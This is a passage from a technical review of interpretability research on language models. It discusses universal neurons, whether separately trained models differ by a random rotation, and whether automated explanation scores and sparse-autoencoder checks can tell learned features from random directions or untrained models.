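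To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues applied several hundred automatic labels to the text, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and calculated how much of a neuron's variance each label explains. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear interpretation. In GPT-2 medium, several families of these neurons are in layers 0 to 5, the first quarter of the model.

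| Family | What the neurons respond to | Main layers (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One particular word or part of a word | 0–1 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | 0–2 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No concentration |

Neurons for single tokens were the most common family. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to the letter on its own and second most to tokens beginning with it. These are about the simplest features a layer could have, but a test based on meaning or grammar would miss them. So the early layers contain some neurons that match a feature very well and that no random mixture of neurons in another model can reproduce.

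The early layers also contain many neurons of the opposite kind. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active on a large share of all tokens and write almost exactly the reverse of the pattern they read, like the erasing neurons that Kearney noticed in layer 1. Nearly all of them are in the first quarter of the model, and they have little excess correlation. An average over an early layer would therefore combine very different neurons, and could be low even if the best neurons for each feature were excellent.

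Universality doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning either. Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that such neurons share a common feature but differ in the rarer things they also respond to. Those rarer responses would barely affect correlations measured over ordinary text.

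*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study with a nearly identical title, followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching off the first layer's universal neurons had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions. Part of this effect may be due to their position, since any change to the first layer affects all later layers, whatever the neurons represent.

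The two studies show that some neuron axes recur and that those neurons are often interpretable. Neither study scored random directions on the labels, so they don't measure how much better neurons match each feature than random directions do. A brief search in December 2026 found no study that makes this comparison layer by layer for the MLP neurons of a current model. The closest is the 2023 comparison on word pairs in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B.

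### Do separately trained models differ by a random rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict even the small gap in residual coordinates. McCann ran the same text through nine Pythia-70M models that started from different random weights. Using one model as the reference, McCann calculated the rotation R that best aligns its residual stream with that of each other model, at seven places in the network. McCann concluded that the resulting 56 rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. If so, no coordinate in one model would correspond to any coordinate in another, and the gap that de Varda and colleagues measured between Pythia models should be zero.

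Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I. With d = 512 coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2(R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + R_dd)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation sum to nearly zero, so the distance should be about √1024, or 32. McCann measured 31.99. But the comparison assumes that coordinate 1 in one model corresponds to coordinate 1 in the other, and nothing in training fixes their order. Suppose both models had the same 512 perfectly meaningful coordinates in a different order. R would then be a shuffle, with a single 1 in each row and, on average, only one of those 1s on the diagonal. The distance would be √1022, or 31.97, almost the same as for a random rotation.

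McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R, which give the angles by which R turns different planes, with those of random rotations, and found that they matched closely. A shuffle of the coordinates would also pass this test, because each cycle in the shuffle contributes evenly spaced angles.

McCann measured the distance from R to the nearest shuffle, which would be 0 if the models had the same axes in a different order, and found 29.6. If even a quarter of the coordinates had an exact counterpart, the distance would be about 26. So the residual axes of these models are mostly unrelated, as McCann says.

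McCann attributes the difference between 32.0 and 29.6 to luck, because the nearest of so many shuffles will fit any random matrix a little. We can check this roughly. The entries of a random rotation of this size behave like normal draws with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The largest of the 512 entries in a row averages 3.04 standard deviations, or 0.134. If every row could use its largest entry, the distance would be

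√(1024 − 2 × 512 × 0.134) ≈ 29.8

A real shuffle has to use each column exactly once, which puts the distance expected by chance at about 29.9. The measured distance, 29.6, is slightly smaller. We would see about this difference if ten of the 512 coordinates had an exact counterpart, or if all of them had a very weak one. The difference is too small to rely on, and chance would explain more of it if McCann's search also counted matches with reversed sign.

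The same arithmetic shows why a small gap could go unnoticed. In the final Pythia models, de Varda and colleagues found gaps of 0.009 to 0.017, depending on model size. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that each entry of R is the correlation between a coordinate in one model and a coordinate in the other. Raising every best match by 0.014 would then move the nearest shuffle from 29.9 to 29.7 and leave the other two measurements almost unchanged. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, a small average gap would be compatible with everything McCann measured, though it would contradict the conclusion that the rotation is exactly uniform. Rotating the axes and scoring them again, as de Varda and colleagues did, is a more sensitive test.

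McCann found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the first model reconstructed the middle and late layers of the others worse than a constant would. Applying R first raised the share of variance it explained to between 85% and 99%. But even with R applied, the learned features' activations had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models, so the improvement doesn't show that the models are rotated copies of each other. Good reconstruction isn't evidence of shared features, because in a much smaller model that McCann also studied, a sparse autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same covariance as the activations.

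### Reading features from signs alone

A far stronger claim for the native residual axes comes from Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*: that they already suffice for reading features, with no need to learn any directions. Nalagatla gave each vocabulary token on its own to four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and kept only the sign of each residual coordinate. For a category such as animals, Nalagatla chose 50 example tokens. If p is the share of examples for which a coordinate is positive and q the share of the whole vocabulary, the coordinate's score is

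AUC = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

Coordinates that score at least 0.75 form the category's sign pattern, and any other token's score depends on how many of those signs it shares. Across 175 categories, the patterns had a mean AUC of 0.975 to 0.993, depending on the model. The best single coordinates averaged 0.77 to 0.84.

In untrained models, the best single coordinates averaged only 0.60 to 0.68, so training creates whatever the method detects. Other controls used random sets of example tokens and random signs. None of them rotated the axes, which is the control that the claim needs, because counting signs should work along random axes too. If two vectors are at an angle θ, a random axis gives them the same sign with probability

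1 − θ/180°

Vectors 60° apart have the same sign on about two thirds of random axes, and unrelated vectors, which are 90° apart, have the same sign on half. With 2,560 axes, as in two of the models, chance changes these shares by only about 0.01. If the tokens for animals point in similar directions, counting matching signs will therefore separate them from other tokens in almost any basis.

The patterns also involve many coordinates, about 900 of 2,560 for each feature that Nalagatla found without labels in Qwen 3.5-4B. Flipping the signs of a category's pattern during a forward pass made the model much less likely to produce words from that category. Flipping a single coordinate had no effect, which began only at around 200 to 500 coordinates. A feature spread over hundreds of coordinates is a direction in the sense used here. Nalagatla counts it as aligned with the axes because a trained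 probe gives each coordinate a weight of the expected sign, but that would also be likely in a rotated basis if the coordinates are only weakly correlated.

The scores for single coordinates address the question more directly, but their threshold at zero makes them depend on how often a coordinate is positive across the vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for every animal and for half of all other tokens scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75, the highest score possible for a coordinate that is positive for half the vocabulary. A higher score requires a coordinate that has one sign more often than the other. Native coordinates could therefore score higher or lower than rotated ones simply because more or fewer of them have this imbalance.

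Nalagatla also applied the method to MLP neurons in one late layer of each model. The best neurons averaged 0.79 to 0.86, and the best residual coordinates averaged 0.77 to 0.84 on the same data. We would expect neurons to do clearly better if the method depended on special axes, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and there are more than three times as many neurons as coordinates.

Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B show opposite trends in the early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, 153 of the 175 categories had a coordinate scoring at least 0.75 in the embedding, but only 55 did after four of the 34 layers. In Mistral 7B, the number rose over the same stretch, from 96 to 167 of the 171 categories tested. Without rotated axes for comparison, we can't tell whether these changes reflect how well features line up with the coordinates or only how well each layer separates the categories. Adding that comparison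 would take little compute, because it needs only one random rotation of the activations before taking their signs.

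## Scoring written explanations of neurons and of random directions

Probes and matching scores work only for features that someone has thought of and labelled, so a neuron could track something precise that isn't on any list and still score badly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs no list. One language model is given text on which a neuron is active and writes an explanation. Another predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the neuron's score depends on how good the predictions are. The method works for any direction, so it can also score random mixtures of neurons.

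### One neuron, step by step

Neuron 111 from the first section fires on "factors" after "prime" and at the end of "International Coven". The method would handle it in four steps, illustrated here with an invented explanation and invented numbers.

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of short excerpts and keep the ones on which the neuron is most active. Suppose most of them contain "prime factors".
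2. Show some of these excerpts to a language model, the explainer. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the format: a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation. Suppose the explainer writes "the word 'factors', especially in mathematics".
3. Give this explanation and some new excerpts, without activations, to a second model, the simulator. It predicts an activation for each token.
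4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| prime | 0 | 0 |
| factors | 6 | 10 |
| of | 0 | 0 |
| twelve | 0 | 0 |
| risk | 0 | 0 |
| factors | 0 | 5 |
| International | 0 | 0 |
| Coven | 4 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.67. A better explanation, "the word 'factors' after 'prime'", would remove the false prediction for "risk factors" and raise the correlation to 0.81. Only an explanation that also covers "Coven" could raise it further, so a polysemantic neuron scores lower unless its explanation covers everything that activates it.

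Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts chosen for the last two steps may not activate them at all. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes strongly activating excerpts with random ones, usually five of each.

There was also a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs. If D_sim is the average change this causes in the model's next-token predictions, and D_mean the change from fixing the neuron at its average value, then

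ablation score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean

For example, changes of 0.02 and 0.10 give a score of 0.8. This test takes far more computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Explanation scores in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain and simulate all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL (6,400 in each of 48 layers). *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was only 0.15. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of those weren't very interesting.

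Explanation scores were higher for early neurons than for late ones and fell with depth. These scores don't show that the neuron axes in early layers are special, though they seem to contradict the idea that early neurons are especially hard to interpret. Early activations are closer to the tokens, which makes any direction there easier to describe. The GPT-2 XL study included a comparison with a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from its average on the current token. In layer 0 of a Pythia model, where the MLP receives only the current token, such a table would be exactly right for every neuron and every random mixture of neurons. To conclude that the axes are special, we would need to find that random directions from the same layer score lower.

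Another bias lowers the scores of some early neurons. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explainers sometimes missed patterns centred on the previous or next token. A neuron that detects the second word of a pair follows this kind of pattern.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easy to explain. They start with a random direction, and GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations. An optimizer then adjusts the direction so that its real activations correlate better with the simulated ones, and GPT-4 explains the new direction. Atkinson and Feucht give the results for layer 10, which is in the first quarter of the model. The optimized directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. The average for the layer's neurons was 0.147.

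This early layer therefore contains directions that are far easier to explain than its neurons. But optimized directions, like the best rotation in earlier sections, give an upper bound rather than a baseline, so neurons could score far below 0.718 and still be much better than random directions. The bound is even looser than the one from a rotation, because each search can end wherever the score is high, and several searches could find the same few simple features.

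OpenAI also reports that training models with different nonlinearities improved the scores. We would expect this if the nonlinearity helps features line up with neurons. But a new nonlinearity could also make the whole layer easier to explain, in which case the scores of random directions would rise too.

### Neurons and random directions in Pythia-70M

Later in 2023, the project behind Cunningham et al.'s sparse autoencoder paper applied the same scoring to Pythia-70M, including to random directions. Its preliminary experiments covered the MLP neurons in layer 1 and the residual stream at layer 2. The model has six layers, so the MLP result is from an early layer, while the residual stream result is from a third to half of the way through the model.

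The researchers took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 web texts and ranked the fragments by a direction's average activation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of the top 20 fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's activations on five other top fragments and five random ones. Because each explanation was expensive, they scored only 40 to 150 directions of each type.

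In the layer 1 MLP, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Principal and independent components scored no higher than neurons, although the first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether neurons scored higher than random directions.

A sample of this size could easily miss such a difference. Cunningham and colleagues list scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five learned features in the layer 1 residual stream, a standard deviation of 0.28. If the scores of neurons and random directions vary as much, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 0.12 with 40 directions in each group and 0.06 with 150. The average neuron in GPT-2 XL scored only 0.15, so a test with 40 of each could fail to detect a difference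 even if neurons scored twice as high as random directions.

The project checked whether thresholds explain the advantage of the learned directions. Adding a similar threshold to random directions did not noticeably improve their scores, and the learned directions still scored higher without their own thresholds.

The score also depends on the explainer. One learned direction in the layer 1 MLP fired on "£", "€" and "$" in a list of prices, with activations of 5.5, 3.7 and 4.9, and was zero on the other 11 tokens. GPT-4 explained it as the dollar sign, and that explanation scored 0.38. On that list alone, predicting activity only on "$" gives a correlation of 0.55, while predicting it on all currency symbols would give 0.98. A weak explainer can lower the scores of both neurons and random directions and shrink the gap between them.

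In the residual stream, the native coordinates scored much higher than random directions, higher than the MLP neurons, and about as high as the learned directions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the residual stream to have no special axes. When they scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned directions scored higher than all the alternatives on both.

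The native residual coordinates' advantage over random directions came mostly from differences between whole fragments. Some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, for example one that consists mostly of numbers. Given the explanation "numeric values", the simulator can tell which fragments have high activations without predicting any of the differences between tokens within a fragment. The comparison by de Varda and colleagues could pick up the same kind of advantage, since it averages activations over each sentence.

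Cunningham and colleagues later scored 150 directions of each type in every layer's residual stream. The learned directions scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as independent components in layer 4, and only slightly higher than the alternatives in the last layer. The researchers suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, and that some are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them.

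### How much of the score comes from choosing the passage

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into a part from within excerpts and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation is r_w within excerpts and r_b between excerpt averages. Suppose 36% of a direction's variance lies between excerpts, so η is 0.6. A simulator that recognises only the topic of each excerpt predicts the same value for every token in that excerpt. Then η̂ is 1, the first term disappears, and the score can still be as high as 0.6.

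Chen tested how much this matters for 400 neurons from the GPT-2 XL study. The published data list each neuron's five top excerpts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens averaged a score of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. For neuron 5861 in layer 12, for example, it scored 0.147 and GPT-4 scored 0.036.

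GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But the result shows that a score of 0.16 is possible without any explanation. Random directions can benefit in the same way, depending on how strongly their activations differ between excerpts. A fair comparison would separately report the part of the score that comes from within excerpts, and would also score each direction with an explanation written for a different direction. Chen used this second control with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. On the same 400 neurons, Jev's average score was 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the explanations contain information about the neurons.

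Newer scoring methods often replace the simulation with a yes-or-no question. In fuzzing, a model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for learned features from layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2. Passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and inactive passages had 3.6. A rule that only compares a passage's number of marks with the number used for inactive passages had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 97%, while the language models that read the explanations reached 84%.

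Evening out the marks hardly changed the accuracy of one of these language models, so it may not have relied on them. The marks would still be a problem when comparing neurons with random directions, because the number of marks in inactive passages depends on how many tokens activate the direction, and a typical random direction is active on far more tokens than a typical neuron.

Individual scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored about 250 learned features from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, another 12-layer model. The random choice of activating excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten best features in one draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were more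 stable, so a comparison should average over many neurons and random directions rather than look for a few outstanding ones.

### Why the strongest examples flatter any direction

Showing the explainer only the strongest activations can make an arbitrary direction look meaningful. The 2021 study *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that the top sentences for a neuron, or for a direction that mixes many neurons, could share one clear theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. The researchers traced this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections.

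Clustered activations can make a random direction seem to represent a topic. Suppose a collection has 100 topics with 1,000 passages each, and the activations for each topic form a cluster. Suppose also that, along a random direction, the topic averages have a standard deviation of 3 and the passages within each topic have a standard deviation of 1. The highest topic average is then typically about 7.5, and the next about 6.4. Around 15 passages from the highest topic have values above 9.7, compared with fewer than one from all the other topics together, so the ten passages with the highest values would nearly all be about the same topic. In a collection with different topics, the same direction would seem to represent something else.

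The size of the collection also affects the explanation. Across 10 billion tokens, most of neuron 111's strongest responses were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A collection of 50,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each has only about 3 million tokens and might not contain any of these words. The explainer would then see other examples and describe the neuron differently.

Simulation on random excerpts should catch such mistakes, but five excerpts are too few. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If a share p of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

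1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The explanation would get a perfect score almost every time, even though half of it is wrong.

### Errors in the best explanations

Huang and colleagues looked for such errors directly in 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fit the explanation.

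On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that matched their explanations, and only 50% of the text they fired on matched. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these neurons, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

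The test is strict because any activation above zero counts as firing. A neuron whose strong activations all fit the explanation would still fail if its weak ones didn't. But the test measures whether the neuron represents only the named feature.

As a baseline, Huang and colleagues tested each explanation on neurons picked at random from a layer. They also trained a simple classifier on one or more neurons, chosen at random or for having the most similar explanations. The table gives the F1 scores for both.

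| Neurons the classifier reads | Random neurons | Neurons with the most similar explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The choice of neuron makes a large difference when the test uses only one, but when it uses 16 of the layer's 6,400, random neurons do nearly as well as the ones whose explanations match. Much of the information needed for this test is therefore spread widely through the layer. The baseline uses other neurons rather than random mixtures of neurons, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons do better than random directions.

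Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing the group's activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers grouped neurons with related explanations, such as all those about numbers, and ran similar swaps on tasks like unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities.

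Neurons chosen by their explanations usually changed the answers no more often than randomly chosen neurons did, with numbers the exception. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words on the test inputs had a much larger effect, so the poor result is due more to the explanations than to the neurons.

In these experiments, swapping the whole first MLP layer had a strong effect, whereas in the middle and later layers a strong effect required swapping several consecutive layers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

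### Sorting passages without an explanation

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features without using written explanations. In each trial, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates either A or B. It had to decide which unit the last excerpt belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time. If a unit responds to one clear feature, its excerpts resemble each other and the task is easy.

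They ran two versions of the test, with 500 trials per setting. One used the ten excerpts with the strongest activations. In the other, they sorted a unit's excerpts by activation, divided them into ten groups of equal size and drew one from each, so that the judge saw weak activations as well as strong ones. They again split each neuron by sign and counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the k strongest in its layer.

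With the strongest excerpts, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. Over the full range, they did noticeably worse, especially when a larger k included weaker activations. This fits the earlier findings that a neuron can have one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several others at weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's wider range of activations forms several groups, each of which makes sense on its own.

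The experiment used layer 22 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, so it doesn't show how well explanations of early neurons would score. It also didn't include random directions. Explanations of those might also score well on the strongest excerpts, for the reasons behind the BERT illusion, so the tie between neurons and transcoder features isn't evidence that neurons are easier to explain than random directions. Running the full-range version on random mixtures of neurons would be more informative, because a mixture's weaker activations are less likely to come from a single topic.

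## Checking whether the score itself can detect learned features

A high interpretability score is evidence of a learned feature only if the same procedure gives low scores where nothing was learned. Suppose explanations of the neurons in an early layer score 0.85 on average. If explanations of neurons in a network with random weights also score 0.85 on average, the score must come from the text, the architecture or the scoring method.

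Researchers can check a score by randomizing the model or by randomizing the directions. If the score stays high in a random model, it doesn't depend on what the model learned. If it stays high for random directions in a trained model, it doesn't depend on which directions the tester reads. Random rotations randomize only the directions, so they can't replace a test on a random model.

The main studies of both controls used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons, but they used the same kinds of score. Each item in an SAE's dictionary is called a latent. If x is the activation vector, the SAE computes

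z = f(W_enc x + b)  and  x ≈ W_dec z + c

The encoder W_enc determines how active each latent is, f sets most latents to zero, and the decoder W_dec rebuilds x from the rest. A latent therefore has a read direction and a write direction, as a neuron does.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model.

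| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | Starting values, before training | Starting values, before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

For the re-randomized versions, they drew each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. They took 100 random latents from each SAE, had a language model explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing, the yes-or-no test with marked tokens. The scores were similar for trained and random models, while the noise control scored about as well as guessing. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores generally fell with depth.

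Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a latent. If p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a given token, the latent's token entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens. It is 0 for a latent that responds to only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

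Examples from the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B show what this means for early layers. Each number in the table averages the scores of only four latents, two chosen at random from each layer.

| Version | Score, layers 0 and 4 | Score, layers 24 and 28 | Entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Entropy, layers 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
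| Re-randomized except embeddings | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

With so few latents, the difference in scores in the early layers could easily be luck. In the late layers, the random models' latents score higher than the trained model's because they respond mostly to single tokens, and a latent that fires only on "vegetables" is easier to explain than one that fires on parts of surnames. Entropy clearly separates trained from random models in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones, where the trained model's latents also respond mostly to single tokens.

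A high score doesn't always mean the explanation is right, either. One latent in a fully re-randomized model fires on the token "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The explainer described it as polite expressions of gratitude, yet this scored 0.946. The judge may have relied on something other than the explanation, a problem Chen also found in fuzzing. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object more generally in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores are hard to separate from the process of writing and judging explanations.

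Even a poorly trained SAE can score well near the input. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia-1B SAEs trained on a million tokens with ones trained on a billion. The SAEs with less training reconstructed the activations much worse, but their explanation scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers. The gap in scores became large only deeper in the model.

### Why early layers are the most exposed

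Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the high scores in random models. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create sparse structure themselves.

The first idea is easy to see for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and D contains the features' directions. A random matrix W turns x into

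Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may still find z. Tokens are an extreme case of sparsity because exactly one entry of z is nonzero at each position. Pythia-70M represents about 50,000 tokens with 512 coordinates, so its embeddings are in superposition before any training.

To test whether random layers also create structure, the researchers made artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs could reconstruct this data using much sparser activity than they needed for normally distributed noise. The difference was much smaller after the data and the noise passed through a random MLP, because the MLP's output was fairly sparse whatever its input. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP. Both mechanisms therefore seem possible, and the researchers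 left open which matters more in random language models.

Explanation scores must depend partly on structure in the input. A random layer could turn noise into sparse activity, but the text couldn't explain that activity. The noise control supports this, because its scores fall to chance when tokens no longer have consistent vectors, even though it keeps all the trained weights after the embeddings. The fully re-randomized models score well although their embeddings carry no learned meaning, so it is enough for each token to have the same vector every time it appears.

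This makes scores hardest to interpret in the early layers. In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP receives only the current token, so even with random weights each neuron has one fixed value per token. If a neuron's values before the nonlinearity follow a bell curve centered on zero, the highest value among 50,000 tokens is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above zero. If the token with that value is common enough, it will appear in all of the neuron's top examples, and the neuron will look like a detector for it, even though about 800 other tokens activate it at least half as strongly. The same is true of a random mixture of these neurons, so a list of top examples from layer 0 can look perfectly consistent without any learning.

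Some probing tests depend more on token identity than others. For every passage ending in "prime factors", the test for that phrase had two ending in "factors" after a different word. A detector for the token "factors" would find every "prime factors" passage, but only a third of its detections would be correct, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that scores close to 1 must therefore also use the previous word. A random attention layer can carry some information about that word, so even this test needs an untrained model for comparison from layer 1 onwards.

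### Replies to the random-model result

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several researchers argued that the result reveals a weakness in the scoring method more than in SAEs. Latents for single tokens are the easiest to explain, and SAEs find many of them in random models. The thread also quotes an experiment Anthropic published in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Its SAE had latents for tokens such as "span" and "nature", but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make sense of most latents that responded to more than one token.

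The published version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is compatible with this reply. It claims only that high average scores don't guarantee learned features, and it reports that trained models have more complex latents. Some latents in trained Pythia-6.9B respond to many tokens and still have accurate explanations, while the random versions have no such latents. The reply is less helpful for early layers, where even the trained model's latents are mostly about single tokens.

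*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes checking whether a latent reappears when the SAE is trained again from a different random start. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high explanation scores, but their latents did not reappear. The main experiments used layer 7 of 12, so the check still needs testing near the input. The check also doesn't apply directly to neurons, which don't change when an SAE is retrained. The closest equivalent is to train the language model again, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did to find universal neurons.

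### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random write directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random write directions, but training can move each one as long as its overlap with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
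- The frozen encoder has random read directions that never change, but training can still adjust the thresholds and the write directions.

The baselines' main reported scores are close to those of the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The causal editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact in the model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

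The headline figures don't all come from the same baseline, however. These are the results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

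No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all the layers and designs for which Korznikov and colleagues report significance tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the baselines are equally good, because each setting had only three training runs.

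Two of the baselines are also less random than their names suggest. With a frozen decoder, training still determines which text activates each latent, and explanation and probing scores depend only on those activations. With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have an overlap of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have an overlap of 0.02. Raising the minimum overlap to 0.95 lowers the maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This suggests that good scores don't require the directions to move much, but 0.31 is still far more overlap than chance would give.

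The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a comparison of neurons with random directions, because each latent reads a random direction and applies a threshold. It does noticeably worse than the trained SAE. On the probing test, where guessing gives 0.5, its best latents have about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. These scores can detect some of the difference between learned and random read directions, but a good score for a single latent proves little. With 73,728 latents in the SAE, some will match a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out.

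All of these tests on language models used middle or late layers (12 and 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B). The random baselines might do better in early layers, because random directions there can easily pick up information about the current token. We can't infer the size of that effect from results in later layers.

### Features known in advance

Researchers don't know the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up random directions. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as features.

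When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

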